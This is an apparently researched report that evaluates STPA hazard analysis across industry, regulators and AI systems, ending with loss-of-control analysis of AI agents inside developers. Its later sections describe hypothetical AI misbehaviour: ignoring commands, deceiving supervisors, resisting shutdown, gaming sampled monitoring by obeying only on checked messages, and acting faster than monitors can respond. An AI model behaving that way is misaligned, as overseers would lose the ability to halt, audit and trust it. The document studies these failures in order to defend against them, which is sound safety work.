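Leveson concedes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. She argues that many of those published are unfair to STPA because they compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners and use very simple systems. That objection is reasonable, and the fertiliser study avoids it by using experts for both methods. But a critic could reply that if STPA needs an expert to outperform HAZOP, a company without one might do better to stay with HAZOP.

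### Comparisons in aviation

Many more comparisons come from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarises 60 evaluations and uses of the method in an appendix. Most entries come from talks at the annual workshops for STAMP and STPA users, and many are only a few lines long.

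In a study that Thomas presented in 2020, separate teams of professionals each applied STPA, FMEA or fault tree analysis to a cooling system that involved automation and human operators. None of the teams knew about incidents that had occurred after the system went into service. Only the STPA team identified the design flaws that had led to catastrophic events. The flaws included automation that behaved unsafely in certain conditions, flawed procedures and undocumented assumptions about the operators. The study has a similar design to the fertiliser study and raises a similar main doubt. If Thomas picked the system because conventional analysis had already missed a flaw in it, the older methods again started at a disadvantage.

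In another study, Kip Johnson, a doctoral researcher at MIT, compared two analyses of an unmanned aircraft that could detect and avoid other traffic. One team of experts used STPA. Another used a functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which engineers list what an aircraft must do and consider the effects of losing each function. Johnson sorted the ways controllers can fail to coordinate into nine categories. The FHA covered none of the scenarios in five categories, which held about 45 per cent of the known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55 per cent of the scenarios that STPA had found.

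These percentages use what STPA found as the total, so STPA scores 100 per cent however much it missed. Johnson was also developing an extension of STPA for coordination problems, the subject on which he compared the methods. The study is good evidence that FHA is weak on coordination, but it can't show which method would find more hazards of every kind.

The engine maker Rolls-Royce is a more persuasive case because the prediction came before the events. In 2014 one of its engineers applied STPA to an engine control system for a large aircraft. The system had already been through the standard analyses, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis found a combination of engine, sensors, controls and surroundings in which a single cause could defeat protections that were supposed to be independent. It also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and Rolls-Royce had to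 make several late design changes.

The FAA approved control systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without an STPA. On two occasions, such a system unexpectedly shut down both of an aircraft's engines. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the shutdowns happened exactly as the earlier STPA had predicted, including the missing requirements and the confusion among pilots. The changes made after the second event, which included new procedures and a software modification, matched the STPA's recommendations.

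A prediction recorded years in advance is free of the hindsight that affects most accident studies. But someone still has to judge whether the event matches the prediction, and here the judges were advocates of the method. The more specific the original wording, the less room they had to read it generously. For example, "the controller shuts down both engines when it misreads this signal" would be much easier to prove wrong than "the controller gives an unsafe command".

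Several entries in the appendix describe work done outside the group that developed STPA. A researcher at Beihang University in China reported that fault trees and FMEA had failed to prevent the software and hardware behaviour behind 20 serious flight incidents, and that STPA identified the gaps. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, ran STPA alongside its standard methods on a smoke control system and found additional accidents caused by interactions between components. Engineers at the helicopter company Bell planned to copy their STPA findings into the standard analyses, but an FHA could not represent some of them. This difference between the methods doesn't depend on how skilled the analysts are at finding hazards.

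These reports were written independently, but most were presented at a workshop for people who use STPA. An engineer who tried the method and learned nothing new would have little reason to give a talk there. None of the 60 entries describes a hazard that a standard method found and STPA missed. It would be surprising if no such hazard had turned up in so many projects, so the collection probably leaves out results less favorable to STPA.

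### The FAA's evaluation

The main part of Thomas and Van Houdt's report covers the FAA's own trial of STPA. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. More than 80 per cent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors.

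The participants attended meetings and workshops, then applied STPA to real systems that had already passed through the standard process. Afterwards the organisers revealed safety problems discovered in service, and the group compared them with the results of both methods. The participants had found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed. The report does not give the number of systems they analysed, flaws they found or known flaws they missed.

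Most of its published results are participants' opinions, collected in a survey at the end. On every question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed. All respondents said that STPA adds value beyond current practice and is a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. Most also believed that it would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than present methods. However, they already knew what had gone wrong with that aircraft, and some who answered the question had missed part of the discussion about it.

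Regulators review safety analyses for a living, so their agreement that they learned something new from a method is better evidence than the same agreement from a random group of trainees. But these regulators had just spent the project learning STPA, and the report's lead author was a developer of the method. No comparison group spent the same time learning an improved version of FHA, so part of the benefit may have come from re-examining a familiar system with new questions.

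Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the exercises were small, that nobody applied STPA to a full certification project, and that the participants did not speak for their agencies. The recommendations ranged from pilot projects and better training to making STPA mandatory. Some FAA staff in earlier training classes had been less sure how STPA fit into their work. One wrote that it was unclear how an oversight organisation would use the method directly.

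The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after six seminars, four workshops and a forum. Its staff used STPA to find real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked in the design of instruments and controls. They regarded it as a suitable complement to existing reviews. Thomas co-authored that study too, so the two regulators' evaluations are not independent.

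### What Google's pilot can show

Google has applied STPA to the software that runs its services, where the usual loss is an outage, and published a pilot study in 2021. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) reports that two engineers worked on the study part-time for five months and identified defects. Doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

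A claim of this kind assumes that the engineers could have found the defects without knowing about the incidents, that someone would have recognised that those defects mattered more than the others on the list, and that the company would have repaired them in time. Texas City showed that finding a defect early prevents an accident only if somebody acts on it.

The value of four matches also depends on how many scenarios the analysis produced. If the engineers listed five serious defects and four had caused major incidents, the list was a very good guide to what to repair, but if they listed 500, Google would have had to work through many others to reach those four. Comparing the analysis with past incidents also can't reveal hazards that it missed and that haven't caused an outage yet. The pilot suggests that STPA is worth trying on large software systems, but no second team used another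 method, so it can't show that STPA was the best use of the engineers' time.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes one Google outage in enough detail to show what STPA might add. Google sets quotas for the computing resources that its internal services may use. An automatic program, the quota rightsizer, reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota allows. An obvious unsafe control action (UCA) is reducing a quota below what the service needs.

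In 2021, Google's quota rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was much too low. It calculated a new quota from that figure, as designed. A safeguard delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but nobody was told that the change was pending. When the delay ended, the quota fell and a significant outage followed. For those weeks, the system was in a hazardous state that the engineers could have corrected if they had known about it.

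Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into calculating quotas but understood the usage data behind the calculation less well. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they have found the same imbalance in other systems, where engineers often understand the path that carries commands better than the path that carries feedback. An STPA team has to examine both. A conventional review could also have found the faulty usage data if the reviewers had started by asking where each number came from, but none of Google's usual reliability targets required anyone to ask.

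Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that later analyses have revealed hundreds of scenarios, which Google has mitigated before they caused an outage. This is encouraging, but nobody can observe the outages that would have happened otherwise. Google could get closer to an answer by choosing similar services at random, analysing half with STPA, spending the same number of hours on an ordinary design review of the rest, and comparing the two groups' outages after a few years.

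### Do different analysts find the same hazards?

If trained teams got very different results from the same system, a company could not tell whether its design was safe or its analysts had missed something. Several groups later tested this by giving the Rolls-Royce engine controller to people with standard STPA training and comparing their results with those of teams using conventional aircraft safety methods. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the STPA practitioners consistently found the known flaws, including the catastrophic one, while the teams using conventional methods consistently missed them.

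This is some of the best evidence that the method's success doesn't depend on one gifted analyst. But it covers only a short list of known flaws, and the analysts could agree on those while disagreeing about everything else they found. Thomas and Van Houdt give no figure for how much the complete analyses overlapped.

The overlap between two STPA teams' findings would help to estimate how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. Suppose the teams analyze the same system separately. One finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, then its 30 are half the total, which is about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

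The estimate assumes that a scenario found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Two teams that start from the same control structure will both miss whatever it leaves out, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With one STPA team and one HAZOP team, the estimate will probably be too high, because each method directs its users towards different problems. Researchers would also have to decide when two differently worded scenarios count as the same one. A company would still learn more from a rough estimate than from the number of findings alone, as the HAZOP team's 436 actions show.

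Analysts are likely to differ because every later step of STPA depends on the level of abstraction they choose for the controllers, and the right level is hard to choose. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that the company found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a limited time, and that choosing the level of abstraction was the hardest part of a two-day workshop. Someone who draws every server separately will have too much detail to work with, while someone who draws the whole data centre as one box may hide an important interaction.

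Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team should typically include an expert facilitator, and that leading a team well generally takes years of experience on large projects. They warn that "success is limited" without enough training, practice and a qualified facilitator. The warning is sensible, but it makes claims about STPA harder to test, because an advocate can blame any disappointing result on the facilitator. A fair trial would need a definition of a qualified facilitator before the analysis starts.

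### The cost in labour

Leveson and Thomas state in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA has required much less time and far fewer resources than traditional methods. The published figures are scattered, and few compare two methods on the same system.

| Application | Reported effort | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal at the fertiliser plant | Less than half the people and less than half the time | HAZOP | Leveson |
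| Work at L3Harris, a US defence company | Found relevant hazards six times as fast | Standard techniques | Thomas and Van Houdt |
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Nothing | Mylius |
| Google's later analyses | Some engineer-weeks each | Nothing | Falzone and Treynor Sloss |
| The exchange of medical laboratory data in the United States | Interviews with 50 stakeholders, besides the analysis itself | Nothing | MIT |

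The fertiliser plant is the clearest comparison. If "time" there means the length of the exercise, the STPA team used less than a quarter of the HAZOP team's person-hours. But Leveson does not say how many of the 436 HAZOP actions the smaller STPA team would also have recommended. If it missed many of them, the plant would still need a HAZOP, and STPA would add to the total person-hours. Leveson says researchers still need to compare the costs of the two methods.

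Reports also conflict on how much training STPA requires. The British defence company BAE reported that STPA, unlike other techniques, did not require extensive training. L3Harris found it difficult to train people effectively without expert instructors. The nuclear regulator's staff learned the concepts without much trouble, and their experience with other methods did not hold them back. Thomas and Van Houdt, however, describe the change of mindset as the biggest hurdle for many experienced practitioners. These reports may be about different skills, since an engineer can learn to follow and criticise an STPA fairly quickly but needs far more practice to lead one.

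A company's first STPA will therefore take more work than its tenth, and a comparison that counts only the hours spent on the analysis will make whichever method its staff already know look better than it is. The engineer-weeks in the table also leave out the time needed to fix the problems found. Google fixed some with quick patches and scheduled the rest as ordinary engineering work.

### Language models as analysts

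STPA is laborious, but Mylius argues that a systematic method lets language models do a larger share of a hazard analysis, which reduces the burden on human experts. This is plausible for the repetitive steps. Once a team has drawn the control structure, a model could draft a sentence for each of the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) for every control action. It could also check that every UCA has a context and a link to a hazard.

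Google found an earlier step, building the control structure, the hardest to teach, and an AI model may have difficulty with it for similar reasons. The design documents might not mention that an operator ignores a certain alarm, or that nobody receives a message about a pending change. A model that works from those documents alone could repeat the designers' mistakes about how the system works. It might also invent a sensor or command that the system doesn't have, which would then lead to convincing UCAs based on it.

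Counting UCAs would be an especially poor way to evaluate a model, since it can produce hundreds in minutes. A better experiment would follow the fertiliser study by giving the model only the documents available before an accident, then having reviewers check whether it found the flaws that later contributed to the accident. An unpublished incident would be better than a famous case such as Texas City or the 737 MAX, because the model has probably seen the official investigations of those in its training data.

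The reviewers should not know whether a person or a model wrote each analysis, and they should record invented findings as well as missed ones. Their hours should count as part of the work the method requires. If an expert needs a week to find the three useful scenarios in a list of 500, the model may have saved very little work.

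## What changes when part of the system is a learned model?

The emergency braking software in the earlier illustration follows rules that engineers wrote, so an analyst can find the one-second wait in its specification and ask whether it is short enough. A learned model gets its behaviour from training. Its developers choose examples, a score that measures success and a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the score is high. When a model learns to sort camera images into pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles, nobody writes the rule it uses to tell them apart.

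A learned model makes every step of an STPA harder. In a large neural network, the process model is spread across millions or billions of numbers, so an engineer can't simply read it off. The network also has no complete specification of what it should do with every input, which makes it less clear what "each part worked as specified" means. If a model mistakes a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle, one engineer may call that a component failure, and another may say that the model did what its training made it do. Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so a team that retrains a classifier on new images has to test all of it again. An engineer who shortens the wait to 0.6 s, by contrast, can check that the rest of the program is unchanged.

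*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that STPA already deals with opaque controllers, because it covers people. Nobody can inspect an operator's mental model directly, and people learn, change and sometimes deceive. An analyst can still work out what a controller needs to know and what feedback would supply that information. The analogy is weaker for remedies. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, which would all share the same blind spot.

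### Three systems and a guideline

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), an early adaptation of STPA, applies the steps in its handbook to three systems with very different kinds of model.

| System | Kind of model | Who or what acts on the output | One hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression, a weighted sum of measurements | A physician | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
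| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | An insulin pump, with no person in between | The patient gets a larger dose than needed |
| Storyboards for video | Text-to-image generator | An artist | False or harmful content spreads |

PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for applying STPA to AI systems, keeps the method's four steps but changes what analysts look for in each.

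The list of losses becomes broader. For the storyboard tool it includes loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility, and for the sepsis model it includes loss of the babies' privacy. People disagree about such losses far more than about plane crashes. PHASE can't settle the disagreement, but a written list lets an outsider see what the analysts left out.

Analysts then draw the system's boundary around a process, such as collecting data, developing the model or using it on a ward. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they could see or control little of what a model represents internally, so a boundary around the model alone would contain little that anyone could act on. Each of the three systems had three boundaries, each with its own control diagram.

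Some of the resulting hazards would fail the handbook's tests. "The physician misunderstands the output", for instance, describes a cause rather than a hazard. A team that starts from it may miss that a physician who understands the output could still treat a baby too late because the alarm came after the laboratory had closed.

A learned component may have no fixed place in the control structure, a problem that did not arise with the car. If physicians are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, the model acts as a sensor and its alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the model becomes a controller above the physician, even with its code unchanged. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew two diagrams of the ward, one for each hospital policy. For the team that trains it, the model is a controlled process.

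The insulin system has a more stable structure but a gap in its feedback. The learned controller sets the dose, the pump delivers it, and a monitor reports the patient's glucose level. The patient has no direct channel to the controller or the pump. If the monitor gives a wrong reading, the diagram shows no way for a patient who feels ill to correct it.

The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the insulin system and 12 in the use of the sepsis alarm. The four types of UCA applied almost unchanged, since an alarm can be missing, false or late, or there can be too many alarms. Defining the context took more work, because an alarm is late when the physician no longer has time to test and treat the baby, and that depends on the ward as much as on the model. Some UCAs came from malfunctions, but many came from poor design choices or poor communication. For example, a developer might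 set the wrong threshold for a filter that blocks harmful images, or might receive the safety requirements too late to meet them before launch.

For the last step, PHASE adds a class of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use changes the model's capabilities faster than the safeguards around it change. Rismani and colleagues say traditional STPA does not typically consider this because it deals with systems of fixed capability. That overstates the difference, since a change in a catalyst's composition was central to Leveson's account of the explosion at Moerdijk. But AI developers update their models routinely, much more often than a chemical plant changes its catalyst.

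### What an audit of the model would miss

Rismani and colleagues argue that the sepsis model could pass an audit of its own accuracy and fairness while babies still came to harm, because the harm depends on how a physician responds to an imperfect alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 babies have sepsis, and that the model raises an alarm for 90 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be right.

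A physician who treats each alarm as a diagnosis will give antibiotics to 95 babies who don't need them. A colleague who notices that most alarms are false may start to ignore them and so miss some of the 45 babies who need treatment. Both hazards can arise from the same model with the same audit result. They would also arise if everyone could read the model's formula, as with a linear regression, so a transparent model doesn't remove the need to analyse how people use it.

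The diagrams of the development process also showed missing feedback. Teams often train a model on data that another group collected earlier for another purpose, and they have no way to report problems back to that group. In the text-to-image case, the analyst responsible for safety requirements got no feedback from the data scientist who was supposed to meet them. Rismani and colleagues suggest formal approval of data quality as a possible remedy.

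This evidence shows that the method can produce plausible hazards for learned systems, but it doesn't measure how many. The lead author carried out the analyses, and experts and co-authors checked them. At the time, the sepsis model ran in the background without influencing treatment, and the insulin controller was still a research project, so there were no accidents to compare with the findings. The team compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models and judged that STPA took better account of how a company organises its work. They acknowledge that control and feedback describe some relationships poorly, such as people making a decision together, and that analysts may reach different results.

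### Training is a control loop

In use, the sepsis model is part of a control loop with the physician and the baby. During development, it is the controlled process in another loop. The developers control it by choosing the data, scoring rule and settings, and evaluation gives them feedback. Their process model is what they believe the trained model has learned to do.

Evaluation can mislead the people who rely on it, as the level transmitter misled the operator at Texas City. One hazard on the sepsis list is that the training data contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, a model could learn that babies who have had a certain blood test are often ill. It would score well on old records, including test records from the same hospital, because they would contain the same clue. But on the ward, the model is supposed to raise the alarm before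 anyone suspects sepsis, so the clue would not be there yet.

In the insulin case, part of the danger is that a developer who rewards quick drops in glucose may get a controller that achieves them while harming the patient's long-term health. A simulator built on too narrow a group of patients would not reveal the error for anyone outside that group. No component breaks in either case. Barrett and colleagues describe the general problem, in which the developers intend one objective, the reward encodes a slightly different one, and the tests don't include any situation where the two would lead to different behaviour.

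The two loops also affect each other. Suppose the sepsis alarm works, and physicians treat some babies so early that a laboratory never confirms the infection. The hospital's records may then list these babies as healthy. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it could learn that the signs that led to early treatment are harmless, and the alarm would get worse at detecting sepsis. To prevent this, the developers need feedback from the ward about which babies were treated because of an alarm. An analyst who drew only one of the loops would have no reason to ask for that feedback.

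Elif Ayvali's essay *Beyond Alignment* (2025), on what AI developers can learn from safety-critical industries, also applied STPA to AI development. Barrett and colleagues cite the essay and Mylius's study as examples of work that uses detailed control models with many loops.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing on public roads struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the road was dry and had street lighting.

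The system combined radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a camera, according to KPBS (2019). *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes NTSB findings that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes another NTSB passage, according to which the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

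According to BTW Media's summary of the case, part of that delay arose because the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg and discarded useful history of her movement when it did, much as the software in the braking example restarted its count. Learned classifiers often switch between labels for an unusual object, and a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. But the tracking software could have kept the history even when the label changed. A test of the classifier alone would have found some wrong labels, and a test of the tracker with steady labels might have found no problem.

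By the time the system recognised that a collision was imminent, it was in a situation that, KPBS reports, the braking system was not designed to handle. In effect, the designers had disabled emergency braking in this kind of emergency and left the operator as the last means of control.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's test division for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. METRO Magazine quotes the NTSB as describing an "inadequate safety culture". A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking, so the company had a source of feedback about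 her attention. The finding of poor oversight suggests that the company made too little use of this feedback.

Each control depended on the next. Weak perception would have mattered less if the car could have braked hard at the last moment, and the limits on braking would have mattered less if the operator had been attentive. But an operator whose car drives itself without incident for long stretches has good reason to think she doesn't need to watch. Telling her to pay attention would have been a weak safety constraint unless someone checked whether she did.

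Investigators also found too little federal and state oversight of automated vehicle tests, according to TTNews' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, uses the crash to compare ways of analysing accidents. A related guide from the RAC Foundation, a British transport charity, includes a map of the actors involved and an AcciMap, which charts contributing factors at each level from government down to the road. Like CAST, an AcciMap can trace causes above the driver.

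### What the road-vehicle standards cover

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. It offers little help when a sensor and a computer work as designed but still fail to recognise a pedestrian. A newer standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers such failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It requires manufacturers to look for hazards caused by gaps in the specification, limits in a component's performance and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

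All three were present at Tempe. The designers had not provided for jaywalkers, the classifier kept changing its label, and it was easily foreseeable that a bored operator would look at a phone. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should also test to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations and, because some will remain when a car goes on sale, keep watching for them in use. STPA is one of the methods they use to look for such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance specific to AI, including on the data that developers use for training and testing. In STPA terms, this makes the training loop part of the system being analysed.

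These documents cover how a manufacturer should do its engineering, but not who may test a car on a public road. The NTSB wanted federal regulators to review companies' plans before such tests. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety regulator, was responding to a recommendation that it require companies testing these systems to submit safety self-assessments. Such a requirement would give the regulator feedback from every company, including those that don't follow the standards.

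### How control of an AI system can be lost

In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" can mean anything from the sudden escape of a superhuman system to a slow growth of human dependence on AI. Barrett and colleagues start from the plainer meaning in STAMP, in which people have lost control of a system once it operates outside its safety constraints. They want a catalogue of the causes of this loss of control that an analyst can consult in the last step of an STPA.

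Barrett and colleagues first sketch several archetypes, the forms a control structure can take. People may control an AI directly or control a larger process that contains one. They may work through an automated controller, or use AI to help them decide. Control loops may be stacked, with managers and regulators at the top, or may sit side by side and interfere with one another. The loops also differ between design, development, operation and retirement, and in some an outside person or agent tries to subvert the control. Barrett and colleagues analyse only one archetype in detail, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI while it is in operation.

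For each part of that loop they ask which properties of AI could make control fail. The entries below are a selection.

| Part of the loop | How control can fail | Property of the AI or its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | People see that they should restrict the AI but don't, because their organisation relies on it | Its high value creates dependence |
| Process model | People think that the AI follows the intended goal, and their tests can't show otherwise | Misalignment, meaning a difference between intended and learned goals |
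| Controlled process | The AI ignores commands that conflict with another of its goals | Agency, meaning action independent of the controller |
| Actuators | The AI rejects a genuine command by treating the sender as an impostor | Autonomy |
| Sensors | Supervisors receive partial or false information about what the AI is doing | Deception, or reasoning that nobody can inspect |
| Delays | The AI acts before its supervisors can understand the situation and respond | A difference in speed |

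Several of the causes have more to do with institutions than with the model. After some years without an accident, a regulator may relax a safeguard because it seems unnecessary, when the safeguard or luck was what prevented accidents. BP's executives made a similar mistake with their low injury rate. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of every change, so that someone notices a weakened control before an accident happens.

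Users can read each row of the catalogue from cause to effect or from effect to cause. An engineer responsible for one particular system would read from effect to cause, because starting from the hazard keeps the number of cases manageable. In the row about whether to keep an AI running or shut it down, this reading begins with a violated safety constraint. The analyst asks which command was unsafe, and finds that the supervisor did not use the off switch, or used it for the wrong length of time. Her process model was false because she assumed that the AI had the goals its designers intended, when it has other goals and obeys commands only if they don't interfere with them. The AI properties that lead to this failure are misaligned goals, agency and situational awareness.

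A regulator might read the row from the other end, starting with the premise that some models have misaligned goals and are aware of their situation. The row then leads to a supervisor who has a false process model and so doesn't use the off switch, and finally to the violated constraint. Someone could intervene at each point, for instance by requiring better tests of a model's goals or giving the supervisor a second source of information.

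The row combines two problems that STPA would normally treat separately. In the first, the supervisor trusts the AI and never presses the switch, so she fails to give a necessary command. In the second, she presses the switch but the AI does not comply. Better evidence about the AI's goals would help with the first problem. For the second, engineers would need a switch that cuts the power or the network connection without passing through the AI. An analyst who uses the row as a prompt should write a separate loss scenario for each problem.

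### The chat-monitoring example

Barrett and colleagues tried the catalogue on an imaginary intelligence agency. An AI agent reads the conversations of people suspected of planning terrorism and flags any bomb threat to a human officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the flags with what they learn from other sources. They can change the list of terms the agent should flag, update the agent, or take it out of service.

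In one loss scenario, the agent has learned patterns that predict a bomb plot better than the supervisors' terms do. The supervisors notice that it no longer flags some messages containing those terms and force it to flag them, and more threats then go unnoticed. Their decision was reasonable, because the sample they saw could have come from an agent that had found a better method or from one that had gone wrong. Only a comparison with actual plots, which are rare, could distinguish the two.

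Another scenario concerns how the supervisors sample messages. Suppose that one unflagged message in 1,000 contains a missed threat. If the supervisors read 500 unflagged messages at random, they have about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one missed threat. They would need to read about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. But Barrett and colleagues consider an agent that can predict which messages the supervisors will sample and follows its instructions only for those. Unless the supervisors read every unflagged message, they would find no missed threats and would conclude that the agent was working well. The agent must therefore have no access to the sampling method. An analyst could have written this requirement without settling whether any present model would behave this way.

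The example's official list of losses contains only the explosion. It omits harm to innocent people whom the agent flags by mistake, although the supervisors are supposed to keep false alarms within limits and a later table mentions the people affected by them. An analyst following PHASE would probably have listed wrongful suspicion and loss of privacy at the start. With only the explosion on the list, a UCA such as "the agent flags a harmless conversation" has no hazard to link to, so the analysis will tend to favour more flags.

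Barrett and colleagues found their catalogue straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. But they wrote both the catalogue and the example they applied it to, so this is weak evidence of how well it would serve a team with a real product. They did not compare it with a catalogue built on another method, and they don't claim that it is complete. They say it is an open question whether it could apply to systems far more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody can control such a system, drawing its control structure might at least help its designers see that they shouldn't build it.

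The most restrictive limit at present is the use of a single simple archetype, in which human supervisors oversee a process that contains an AI. The archetype leaves out systems in which several AI agents interact, people and AI share the supervision, or no single controller exists. It also leaves out an AI that modifies itself or its own training, in which case the development and operating loops would merge.

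## What has system-level analysis found where developers use AI agents internally?

AI companies use their own models to write software, including software that trains, tests and monitors later models. The models work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, editing files and running commands with little human help. An agent with this much access may be able to change the controls on its own behaviour. In 2025, Mylius applied STPA to a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models.

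Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The study appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so readers can compare the analysis with events that were not yet public.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, control can be lost without a model escaping, and the loss can be temporary. For example, an engineer has lost control of a change if it will cause serious harm tomorrow and she needs two days to undo it.

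The analysis covers an imaginary company, based on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and on laws in California and the European Union. The company has the safeguards those sources describe. An automated monitor reads the agents' work, a second stage filters what it flags, and a few people review the remaining cases. OpenAI has reported that its monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and that a review follows after about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people review roughly 30 summaries a week. Staff also check an agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, and at least some agents work in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The analysis examines what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

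### A stop command that comes too late

The STPA identifies three controllers. The safety and security team can stop a running agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The software engineer who assigns the work can also stop the agent, instruct it and change its permissions. The third controller is the agent itself, which controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. It is also a controlled process for the team and the engineer.

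One of the eight hazards, H-4, is that the safeguards do not match the capability or autonomy of the model in use. This can happen without anyone weakening a safeguard, for example when a company installs a better model but keeps its old monitor. The first constraint is that safeguards must always be adequate for the model. The second requires the company to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do.

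One UCA linked to H-4 is that the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues give two main causes. The first is procedural delay, where the team knows it should stop the agent but loses time getting the decision approved. The second is that the warning sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. A company can shorten the procedural delay by letting the person on duty stop an agent without approval, but that won't help if the warning hasn't arrived.

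Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, a warning takes 30 minutes to reach a person, and approval takes another 20. The agent completes 300 actions in that time. Without the approval step, it would still complete 180. The real delay could be much longer, because the published accounts describe monitoring that begins after a session ends, and some sessions last a day. An agent that did something harmful in the first hour of an eight-hour session could work for seven more hours before the 30-minute delay began. By then, automatic systems might have copied its code elsewhere, and stopping the agent would not remove the copies.

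The links between UCAs and hazards are looser than the STPA handbook recommends. A late stop command fits much better under H-6, the hazard that the agent works faster than anyone can detect a problem and intervene, than under the hazard that safeguards are weaker than the model. But the table of UCAs does not link it to H-6, so an engineer tracing requirements back from H-6 would miss it. The column for commands that end too soon or last too long is also empty for all seven control actions, although Barrett and colleagues expected errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent when AI acts faster than its supervisors.

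Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general types. These include overtrust in an agent with a good record, staff who assume that someone else is watching, and a shutdown that works only if the agent cooperates. The researchers did not rank the types because there is too little public data to tell how often any of them occurs.

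### Controls with no named controller

Before running an STPA, analysts can check whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming described in a 2015 MIT thesis, is a way to do this from a concept of operations, an early document that sets out who will control what. The analyst turns each statement into a table row with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and feedback, then looks for empty cells, unassigned responsibilities and controllers that might conflict.

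AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They used it to produce 21 rows and identify about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Some of the rows are shown below.

| Control action | Named controller | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Review code before it joins the shared codebase | Human code reviewer | The code, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
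| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use | None | None |
| Pause or restrict a model when confidence in it falls | None | None |
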